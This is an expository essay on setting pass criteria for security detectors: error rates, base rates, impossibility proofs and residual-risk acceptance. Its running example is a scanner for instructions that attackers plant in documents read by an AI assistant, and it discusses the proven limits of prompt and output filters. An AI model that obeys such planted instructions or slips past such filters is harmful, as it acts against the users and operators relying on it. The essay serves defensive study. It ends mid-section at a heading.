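# Pass criteria for security detectors: perfect detection, known failure modes and layered controls

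## Detectors, their errors and the decision to pass them

A security detector is a device, program or model that sorts events into those to flag as attacks and those to let through. Airports scan luggage for explosives, mail servers scan attachments for malware, and intrusion detection systems monitor a computer network's logs and traffic for signs of a break-in. Developers of AI systems use classifiers, models that assign an input to a category, to screen input from users and outside documents. All of these detectors make mistakes, and the people who decide whether one is good enough to use seldom require it to catch every attack.

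### Two errors and one threshold

A miss, or false negative, is an attack that the detector lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless event that it flags. The miss rate is a share of the attacks, while the false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless events. Much of the confusion about the two rates starts with these different denominators. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives the example of a hypothetical air-cargo screener. In a test, the screener flags 90 of 100 items that contain explosives and 500 of 10,000 that do not, so its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Many authors report the detection rate instead of the miss rate. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

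Most detectors score each event and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The threshold therefore sets both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and this pair of rates is the detector's operating point.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. Flagging events at random produces the straight line between those two points, so a useful detector needs a curve above that line. An error-free detector would reach the point where the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

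A claim that a detector catches 99% of attacks means little without its false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every event catches 100%. Researchers therefore often fix a low false-alarm rate and report the share of attacks the detector catches at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that harmless prompts dominate realistic traffic and even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. If attacks are rare enough, a 1% false-alarm rate is already far too high.

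### A scanner for hidden instructions

An attacker can write instructions into an email, web page or file that an AI assistant reads on a user's behalf, and the assistant may follow them instead of the user's request. In a 2026 post on its security blog, Google calls this indirect prompt injection and distinguishes it from a user manipulating a chatbot directly. One defence that needs little compute is a scanner, a small classifier that checks each document before the assistant reads it.

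Suppose the scanner checks 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 are attacks. It misses 1% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless documents.

Ten in a million is an assumption, but it is roughly right for web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of such instructions, checked the matches by hand and confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The true rate of attacks could be higher, because a keyword search misses unusual wordings, or lower, because many of the instructions were attempts by site owners to protect their content or identify AI crawlers, which not everyone would call attacks. The rate could also be much higher in a mailbox that somebody has deliberately targeted.

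How likely is it, then, that a flagged document really is an attack? Bayes' rule answers this from the base rate (the share of all documents that are attacks, here 0.00001) and the probabilities that an attack and a harmless document set off the alarm (0.99 and 0.005):

P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.002

On an average day, the 10 attacks produce 9.9 true alarms and the 999,990 harmless documents produce about 5,000 false ones. So about one alarm in 500 (0.2%) is real, even though both of the scanner's error rates look excellent.

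The same calculation at other operating points shows which error rate drives the result.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 10 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.001% | 3 | 10 | 41% |

Eliminating every miss barely changes the share of alarms that are real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000 documents, 500 times lower than the scanner's. At that rate, even a scanner that misses three in ten attacks produces alarms worth reading.

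The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small installation that generates 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. He concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several systems in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high to meet the 1 in 100,000 requirement, although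 a few came close.

Axelsson acknowledged that two of his inputs were guesses. He had no measured base rate for intrusions and no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. For the second, he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Better data could raise or lower the required rate, but attacks would have to be vastly more common to remove the problem.

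Recent prompt-injection detectors show the same effect. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two language-model classifiers that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, on a test set that was about half attacks. With 999 harmless inputs per attack, 7% of one classifier's alarms and 4% of the other's would be real. The document scanner faces about 100,000 harmless documents per attack, roughly a hundred times as many.

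Some false alarms are caused by a text's subject matter. When Google searched a public archive of web pages for planted instructions, simple pattern matching returned mostly harmless text, much of it research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Shire and Kim found that their stronger classifier blocked roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they touched on security or on instructions to AI systems. That set is a stress test and does not predict the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic, but it does suggest that a security company would get many more false alarms than a bakery would from the same scanner.

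A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Many scanners cut a long document into passages and flag the whole document if any passage sets off the alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the false-alarm rate per document as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the rate per passage and N is the number of passages, which it treats as independent. For a 2,000-word document that the scanner reads as 402 overlapping passages, 1% per passage becomes 98% per document. Holding the rate for such a document to 0.5% would require a rate of about 1 in 80,000 per passage. Some detectors have no natural unit. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. Nobody can count the places where it correctly stayed silent, so testers report false alarms per metre or per hour instead. In the scanner example, the unit is always one document.

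When the scanner passes a document, it is right far more often than when it raises an alarm. It passes about 995,000 documents a day, and an attack is among them about once every ten days. This is mostly because attacks are rare. Before scanning, 99.999% of the documents were already harmless, so a useless scanner would score almost as well on this measure. The scanner's contribution is to reduce the attacks that get through from ten a day to one every ten days. That reduction holds only while attacks resemble those used to measure the 1% miss rate, and an attacker who knows the scanner can change them.

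### Measuring, passing and relying

People often say that a detector "works" without distinguishing between measuring it, passing it and relying on it. Measuring a detector means estimating its error rates on some set of attacks and harmless events. Passing it means finding that the measurements meet a criterion. Relying on it means letting something of value depend on its verdicts.

A detector's test results can depend more on the test data than on the detector. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the material that an AI agent (an assistant that can call tools such as email search or a bank account) would read. With its threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions inserted into emails, tables and code questions. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 2.1%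 of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's office, travel and banking tasks. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged a plain password-change confirmation with the highest possible score. False-alarm rates across the fifteen detectors ranged from zero to over 90%.

A detector from Horizon-Labs had some of the best results in the same study. It caught 82.2% of one set of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and, at its default threshold, flagged none of 339 harmless outputs. But 339 outputs are too few to show whether it would suit the document scanner's job. If they were a random sample, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms a day at a million documents a day.

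A pass criterion is a condition, stated before the test, that a detector must meet to be accepted for a given use. Cazares calculates that an invented two-stage cargo screener catches 88% of threats and that 78% of its alarms are real, but adds that these values "may or may not be adequate" and that the manager must compare them with the mission's requirements. The criterion must be stated first because someone who chose it afterwards could pass PIGuard by choosing the BIPIA benchmark or fail it by choosing AgentDojo. For the document scanner, a criterion might allow at most 5% misses on a named set of attacks and at most 10 false alarms per million harmless documents. The scanner would easily meet the limit on misses, but its false alarm rate would be 500 times the limit.

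Whether software can rely on a detector also depends on what happens after the verdict. The software can block a flagged document, pass it to a reviewer or log it, and each choice makes different demands on the detector. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this step at eBay by letting three detectors decide the clear cases and having a large language model decide the uncertain ones. The combined system missed 1% of attacks or fewer only when more than 91.8% of all inputs went to the language model, which left the detectors deciding fewer than one input in ten. At that point, the system also blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. These figures would be different in live traffic, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks and the team had set the language model's threshold to avoid misses almost regardless of how many harmless inputs it blocked.

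Operators can rely too little or too much on a detector that has passed its tests. Cazares describes operators who lose faith in such a system and then respond late to its alarms or switch it off. The opposite mistake is to rely on a detector beyond what it passed for, for instance by letting the assistant send money without asking the user because "the scanner checks everything". *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the response to alarms as a separate problem: acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so an organisation needs a policy for when to act.

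### Who sets the criterion

Buyers are best placed to know their own traffic and what they have to protect. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute, advises them to write down their requirements for detection, capacity, upkeep and lifetime cost before they evaluate any product. It also advises them to find out whether an oversight body has its own requirements. Such a regulator wants a minimum that holds for every organisation it supervises, including those that would rather spend less, and it represents people who had no say in the purchase.

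Certifiers, which test products against a published standard, need a criterion that two laboratories would apply in the same way. This can lead them to favour tests that are easy to repeat but don't closely match any one buyer's traffic. In 2007, NIST could not point to a standard test method for intrusion detection products. Developers need a criterion for deciding when to release a product and whether a new version improves on the old one. They usually know the detector best and have the most to gain from a flattering number, and NIST warns buyers that figures from other parties often come without an explanation of how they were produced.

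The people who handle alarms rarely set the pass criterion, and a criterion written only in error rates leaves out their concerns. Cazares observes that developers tend to ask what share of attacks the detector catches, while operators ask what share of alarms are real. In her test of a cargo screener, one item in a hundred contained explosives. With a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, only 15% of the screener's alarms were real threats. She recommends setting requirements for both the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are real.

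None of these parties can expect a scanner to catch every planted instruction. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Some practitioners are much more willing to accept misses. Magonia's *"That Can be Evaded" and the Imperfect Detector*, a post on a security practitioner's blog, argues that a detector with an 80% chance of missing an attack is still worth having if it raises no false alarms and costs little to run. If it replaced the scanner, such a detector would stop two attacks a day and let eight reach the assistant. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those eight attacks can do and which other controls could stop them, and error rates don't measure either. Which detectors that miss attacks should still pass, and on what conditions?

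## Why perfect detection cannot be the general requirement

A detector can meet the simplest condition, that it must not miss any attack, by flagging everything. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) also describes the opposite extreme, a virus scanner that flags nothing and so never raises a false alarm. A definition of perfect detection therefore has to limit both missed attacks and false alarms.

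Perfect detection means no misses on any attack an adversary could mount, at a false-alarm rate the user can bear. Write A for the set of all attacks the adversary could mount and b for the highest bearable false-alarm rate. A detector D is then perfect for a given use if

D(a) = flag for every a in A, and P(D(x) = flag | x is harmless) ≤ b

The condition on misses is a worst-case requirement, so a single attack in A that gets through violates it, however odd or rare. A test without misses can't show that the condition holds, because the test includes only some of the attacks in A. The condition on false alarms is an average over the harmless events the user receives, so a false alarm on a document that nobody will send doesn't count. For the document scanner, b is 10 in a million, as in the criterion suggested earlier.

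Theorists usually study error-free detectors, which always finish and give the right answer on every possible input. Such a detector is perfect for any use, but a detector can be perfect for a particular use without being error-free. The best-known impossibility proof applies only to error-free detectors.

### Programs that contradict their detectors

Cohen (1987) defined a virus in *Computer Viruses* as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly changed copy of itself. He then showed that no error-free virus detector can exist.

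1. Suppose that D is an error-free detector. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly outputs "virus" or "not a virus".
2. D is itself a program, so other programs can include a copy of it.
3. Somebody can therefore write a program C that runs D on C's own code. If the output is "virus", C does nothing. If the output is "not a virus", C infects other programs.
4. If D outputs "virus", C is harmless and D has raised a false alarm. If D outputs "not a virus", C is a virus and D has missed it. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the first step.

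Adding a special rule for C doesn't make the detector perfect, because the amended detector is a new program that has its own contradictory program. Keeping D secret makes C harder for an attacker to write, but the theorem still applies because it only concerns whether C exists.

Evans gives a second proof, based on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this correctly for every program. Evans takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final step that does infect. The combined program is a virus exactly when P stops, so an error-free virus detector would solve the halting problem. The same construction works with other behaviours in place of infection, so a cleverer definition of "virus" would not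 avoid the result.

Cohen had claimed that for any particular virus, somebody can build a scheme that detects it. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that this is false if "detects" means "detects without error". They described a virus that changes its own code as it spreads and has so many possible forms that any detector gives the wrong answer on at least one of them. This goes further than Cohen's proof that every detector fails on some virus, because here a single virus defeats every detector, even if the detector's developers have a sample of the virus and understand it completely. The result holds even if mistaking one virus for another doesn't count as an error.

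These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. As Evans points out, this is hopeless in practice, since a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states. (Evans calls this an 81-digit number, but it has more than 39,000 digits.)

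Chess and White themselves thought these theorems should worry someone buying a virus scanner very little. The theorems prove that each detector is wrong about at least one program, but people may never run that program, and the error may be a false alarm. No user would object if a scanner flagged a contradictory program that does nothing. Chess and White would accept a scanner that catches every form of a virus that can survive in practice and falsely flags a vanishingly small number of the innocent programs on real computers. They saw no reason to think this impossible. For them, Cohen's theorem was useful in practice mainly because it lets experts dismiss, without studying it, any claim to detect all possible viruses.

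A detector could even be perfect in the sense defined above. A machine that runs only programs on an approved list and flags everything else will miss no virus, including those that nobody has written yet, if the approvals are right. A user who never installs anything will never see a false alarm, but everybody else will see one for each new program. Similarly, the only provably safe policy Cohen could find was to stop sharing programs and data altogether, which he thought unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work.

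### Attacks that look like ordinary business

An overcautious detector is affordable only if the harmless events it flags are rare, and in many uses they are common.

A detector works from some description of an event, such as the text of a document or an X-ray image of a suitcase. If an attack and a harmless event have the same description, the detector must treat them alike. Flagging that description produces a false alarm and passing it produces a miss, wherever the threshold is. Choosing at random doesn't help. A detector that flags the description with probability p misses the attack with probability 1 − p and flags the harmless event with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. To miss nothing, a detector has to flag every description that an attack could have. It follows that

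false-alarm rate ≥ P(x has the same description as some attack in A | x is harmless)

Perfect detection is impossible whenever the right-hand side is greater than b.

Suppose an email tells the assistant's user that a supplier has changed banks and asks for payment of this month's invoice to a new account. Suppliers and fraudsters both send such emails, and the wording can be identical. A scanner that sees only the text can't tell whose account it is. If 200 of the million documents a day are genuine requests of this kind, a scanner that must never miss a fraudulent one has to flag all 200, however much training data it has. That is twenty times as many false alarms as the user can tolerate.

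Software has the same problem. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose, or something the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for a free service. Cohen observed that a virus uses system services that other programs use legitimately. By his definition, even a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable programs) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

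The overlap argument depends on the two descriptions being the same, and that premise can be challenged. A scanner that also checks the sender's address and the supplier's payment history can distinguish emails that it could not distinguish by their text. The argument therefore sets a minimum on the errors of a detector with given information, and better information lowers that minimum. How much it falls has to be measured for each use. Attackers counteract this improvement by choosing which harmless events to imitate, and one who has taken over the supplier's mailbox writes from the right address. Some of the deciding facts, such as whether the owner wants the advertisements replaced, may exist only in someone's mind.

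A high false-alarm rate in a test doesn't by itself show that harmless and harmful texts overlap. The classifier that blocked a third of the harmless security-related prompts in Shire and Kim's tests may have been bad at telling apart texts that do differ.

### Detecting altered inputs and classifying them

Even where attacks differ from harmless inputs, a detector may fail once someone deliberately changes the attacks. The clearest theoretical result on this comes from image recognition.

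An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a photograph of a dog that the classifier now labels as a cat. Building classifiers that label such inputs correctly has proved difficult. Many researchers therefore tried to build classifiers that refuse any input that seems altered, which seemed easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that this task is not much easier, assuming unlimited computing time.

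Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance e on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e of x, either labels that version correctly or rejects it. One can convert any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance e/2.

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
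2. If the detector refuses z, the classifier searches all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of x and lies at most e/2 away from it. The search always finds an input, because x is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The input it finds is at most e/2 from z, so it is at most e from x. The detector never accepts an input with the wrong label within that distance of x, so the classifier's answer is right. The classifier's error rate at e/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at e. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect n errors can correct n/2.

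For a neural network, the search in the second step would take far too long for this classifier to be practical, but the classifier is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and worked out how robust a classifier each one's results implied. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that existed at the time. For example, one detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on a standard set of small photographs, against changes of size up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size up to 1.45, when the best classifier at the time achieved 30%. Such a claim is more likely to be wrong than to reflect a huge, unreported breakthrough in classification, because the developers of most of these detectors had tested them only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

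One of the claims was that a detector for handwritten digits missed at most 5% of attacks at a 20% false-alarm rate. This claim also had the overlap problem, because the detector's developers allowed attackers to change an image by more than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into another.

Results for defences with mathematically proven robustness closely match the theorem. On the same small photographs, one such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. A detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against changes twice as large.

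Robust detection may still be possible. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classification must be possible too, and progress on it would carry over to detection. The argument that detection is hard also has a gap, because the classifier in its proof is extremely slow, and slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power.

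The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The number of edited characters would qualify for text, but someone who plants instructions in a document has no reason to make only a few edits. For the document scanner, the theorem is mostly a reason to distrust impressive results against small changes.

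### Filters that are cheaper than the model

An operator could also run a spare copy of the assistant on every document, cut off from email and bank accounts, and watch what it tries to do instead of judging the text itself. Developers cap the length of an assistant's answers, so each run would end and the halting problem wouldn't arise. Someone would still have to decide whether the copy's actions were harmful, and the copy would cost as much to run as the assistant. People use small scanners to avoid that cost.

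In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that the filter's developers may query the model while they train the filter, but that the filter can't inspect the model's internals when it runs. They also assume that harmless prompts are many and varied, and that the filter must accept nearly all of them. The proof also requires time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidates for such puzzles, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

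Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from harmless ones, roughly because the model has time to solve a puzzle and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters on a model's output, in a setting where working out whether an output is harmful is a very hard computation. That limit applies even to filters that run longer than the model.

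Ball and colleagues prove their theorem on prompts using a model they constructed to defeat filters, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. That justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave like the one in the proof. They also conclude that external filters cannot make AI systems safe, which goes further than their theorem. The theorem shows that no filter that uses little computation can work for every model, so a particular model could still have a good filter.

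The theorem also doesn't apply if the filter is as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model. One reason is that, with planted instructions, the operator may trust the model and distrust only the documents. The obstacle is then the cost of running the filter. In eBay's experiment, misses fell to 1% only when the large language model decided more than 90% of inputs.

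### Exact guarantees and what they cover

The strongest objection to these arguments is that some security checks are, for practical purposes, perfect. A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. A genuine, unaltered message always passes, so the check has no false alarms. A forger who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2^128 of being right, and for a well-designed code nobody knows a method that does meaningfully better without the key. The check therefore misses practically no forged or altered messages, as long as the key stays secret and the mathematical assumptions behind the code are correct.

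In the bank-details example, if the supplier tags its emails with such a code, the receiver can reject every request from someone who lacks the supplier's key. But an attacker who has taken over the supplier's computer can use the key, so their email will pass. The code establishes that a holder of the key produced exactly this message, but not that the message is safe to act on.

Machine-checked proofs provide similar guarantees for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to crash it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test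 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, adds that a separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. One bug Claude found, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

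Cohen's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program, so it doesn't forbid any of this. Someone who verifies software can take one program at a time, give up on the difficult ones, and repair a program until the proof succeeds, as Claude did with some of these libraries, whereas a virus scanner has to judge every file it receives. A proof can also make detection unnecessary. If a decoder is proved not to crash on any image under 64 MB, nobody needs to scan those images for ones that would crash it.

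A proof guarantees only the exact statement it establishes, called the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a company that sells verification, argue that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now writing the right specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Faults can also lie in the software that verified code depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of the compression library zlib, which revealed a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof.

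A specification of "malicious" would have to match every malicious input and no others. "The program never writes outside its own memory" is a workable specification because it concerns only what the program does. But whether replacing advertisements is malicious depends on what the owner agreed to, and whether an email about bank details is an attack depends on who sent it and why. No theorem rules out finding an exact definition, but one would have to cover harms that attackers haven't invented yet.

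People can still turn parts of the category into exact rules, such as a rule that the assistant never pays an account the user hasn't approved. Software can enforce this rule on every payment without judging any documents. Evans sees no theoretical reason why controls on behaviour could not be perfect, but he thinks it is difficult to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without also blocking useful programs. The payment rule stops the fraudulent invoice, but it delays the first payment to every new supplier. It also doesn't stop a document from leading the assistant to misreport the terms of a contract.

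A buyer can reasonably demand that the payment rule have no exceptions. For the scanner, the buyer has to decide how many misses to accept, based on how much harm they do and what it would cost to prevent them.

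## Residual risk and the case for accepting misses

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all controls are in place. Almost every control leaves some, so a buyer who refuses to accept any would have to stop using the AI assistant altogether. The argument for passing a detector that misses attacks has five premises:

1. The harm that a miss can do is limited.
2. Reducing misses further would cost more than the harm it prevented.
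3. The same money would reduce more risk if someone spent it on something else.
4. The people who would suffer the harm have accepted the risk.
5. The operator can notice misses and repair their causes.

The case for accepting misses depends mainly on the comparison of costs, because that comparison is the reason to conclude that a stricter detector isn't worth having, even though this one misses attacks. The other premises concern whether the comparison is reliable, whether the money has a better use, and whether the person making the decision has the right to make it.

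### The price of preventing a miss

Suppose a company can choose between two scanners for its million documents a day, 10 of which are attacks. Scanner A misses 5% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless documents. Scanner B, the one from the earlier examples, misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 0.5%. Someone checks every alarm at a cost of $10, and a miss does $5,000 of harm on average. Both prices are invented. The daily cost of a scanner is then

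(attacks × miss rate × harm per miss) + (harmless documents × false-alarm rate × cost per alarm)

Scanner A costs $2,500 in misses and $1,000 in false alarms, or $3,500 in total. Scanner B costs $500 in misses and $50,000 in false alarms, or $50,500 in total. Checking the true alarms adds just under $100 to each. Having no scanner would cost $50,000, because all 10 attacks would get through. At these prices, B is slightly worse than having no scanner, even though it catches 99% of attacks.

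Each day, B prevents 0.4 more misses than A and costs $49,000 more in false alarms, or $122,500 for each extra miss prevented. The choice depends on whether an average miss does more harm than that.

| Harm per miss | Daily cost with A | Daily cost with B | Daily cost with no scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,500 | $50,500 | $50,000 |
| $122,500 | $62,250 | $62,250 | $1,225,000 |
| $1 million | $501,000 | $150,000 | $10 million |
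| $10 million | $5,001,000 | $1,050,000 | $100 million |

The calculation probably overrates B. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, B would need about 100 full-time reviewers and A would need two. Because so few of B's alarms would be real, some reviewers would start dismissing them without reading them properly.

Each further reduction in failures commonly takes more work than the last. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2001), describes how this happens when developers remove bugs from software. In large systems, the probability that the t-th random test reveals a failure falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Developers have to double the total testing to halve this probability, so each halving takes as much work as all the testing before it. Detectors may not follow the same curve, and attackers don't choose their inputs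 at random, but low miss rates were also expensive in eBay's experiment.

Even an improvement that pays for itself may not be the best use of the money. Suppose a miss costs $200,000, so that switching from scanner A to scanner B would prevent $80,000 of harm a day for $49,000. Suppose the company could also limit the payments the assistant can make, which would cost $500 a day in delays and halve the harm of each miss. With scanner A, the limit would prevent $50,000 of harm a day, so the company should introduce it first. Each miss would then cost $100,000, and switching to B would no longer be worthwhile because it would prevent only $40,000 of harm a day.

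US agencies rank repairs in a similar way. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that ranks weaknesses for repair by their exposure to the public, known exploitation, how easily an attack can be automated, and technical impact. FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, applies this to those services in its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). In its strictest class, providers should reduce the impact of the most dangerous weaknesses within 12 hours, but may take 192 days over minor ones that attackers probably can't exploit. Providers have to adopt the rules by 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

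### Who signs for the remaining risk

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022, the current revision) calls a system "adequately secure" if it reaches a minimum tolerable level of security and is as secure as reasonably practicable. The second condition means that any further improvement would disproportionately worsen the system's cost, schedule or performance, break a constraint on the system, or require unacceptable concessions, for example in how people work.

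This is stricter than comparing costs. At $5,000 a miss, replacing A with B costs about $25 for every dollar of harm prevented, which is clearly disproportionate. At $110,000 a miss, B would prevent $44,000 of harm for $49,000. B still costs more than the harm it prevents, but not disproportionately more, so the company would struggle to argue that A was as secure as reasonably practicable. The minimum level can also override the cost comparison. If the company can tolerate at most one miss a week, B passes and A fails, however little A costs.

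NIST acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and depend on context, and that experience with a system may lead its owners to raise either standard. It also warns that evidence that a system meets a set of criteria isn't enough to show that it is adequately secure. A scanner can therefore pass its criterion while the assistant that relies on it is still not secure enough.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the decision. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which is still current, gives this job to a senior manager called the authorising official. Only this official can accept risk, and they can't delegate the decision. They have to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to their own organisation. The authorisation comes with conditions and either an end date or a review schedule.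 For scanner A, the official would be accepting about one miss every two days, at an expected cost of $2,500 a day.

Under NIST's guidance, weaknesses that somebody intends to fix go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the tasks, the resources they need and the dates for finishing them. If the scanner can't read text inside images and the developer has promised an update by March, that belongs in the plan. A weakness that the official has accepted, such as a 5% miss rate, doesn't need an entry. It stays in the assessment report, and the organisation is supposed to watch for changes that would make it more serious. This avoids filling the plan with things nobody will do, but it leaves accepted weaknesses without a repair date that would remind people of them.

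FedRAMP is changing this arrangement for cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026), FedRAMP's new rules retire plans of action for providers with the older type of authorisation. Providers instead report "accepted vulnerabilities", which FedRAMP (2026) defines as weaknesses that a provider doesn't intend to fix fully, or that remain unfixed beyond a maximum overdue period. A weakness can therefore become "accepted" because it stayed unfixed too long, even if nobody decided that the risk was worth taking. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises agencies to review these reports and, where relevant, to keep their own plans of action when they continue to use a service despite such weaknesses.

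### When a single miss could be a disaster

An average loss of $5,000 a miss can hide a small chance of a much larger one. Suppose that 999 misses in 1,000 cost $5,000 each and the other costs $200 million. The true average is then about $205,000, so B is the cheaper scanner. But A misses only about 180 attacks a year, so in roughly five years out of six it would have no $200 million miss. A company that based its estimate on last year's incidents would most likely arrive at $5,000 and choose A.

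If a missed attack would do enough harm, neither scanner is acceptable, because even B misses one every ten days. To expect no more than one miss in a century at 10 attacks a day, the company would need a miss rate of about 1 in 365,000. To be reasonably confident of that rate, a tester would need to run more than a million attacks without a miss, even assuming, generously, that future attacks will resemble the test attacks. The company can compare costs to decide which scanner is better, but it shouldn't conclude from this that the better one is safe to rely on.

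NIST's advice for such cases is "Do not focus on what is likely to happen." Engineers should ask what can happen, decide which losses they are unwilling to accept, and design the system to prevent those losses or limit their consequences. This makes more sense as an order of work, in which the company first uses other means to rule out the losses it could not survive and then compares costs for the rest. Taken literally, the advice doesn't help in choosing a scanner, because any scanner could miss a document that does terrible damage.

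The best reply to the objection that harm may be unlimited is that the operator can often limit it. If software caps the assistant's payments at $10,000 a day, the operator can lose at most that much a day through payments, whatever the scanner misses. The reply fails where no such cap exists. An operator can't recall confidential files once someone has published them, and if the assistant needs those files to do its job, the operator may have to either give up that job or accept a risk it can't limit.

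### When someone else suffers the harm

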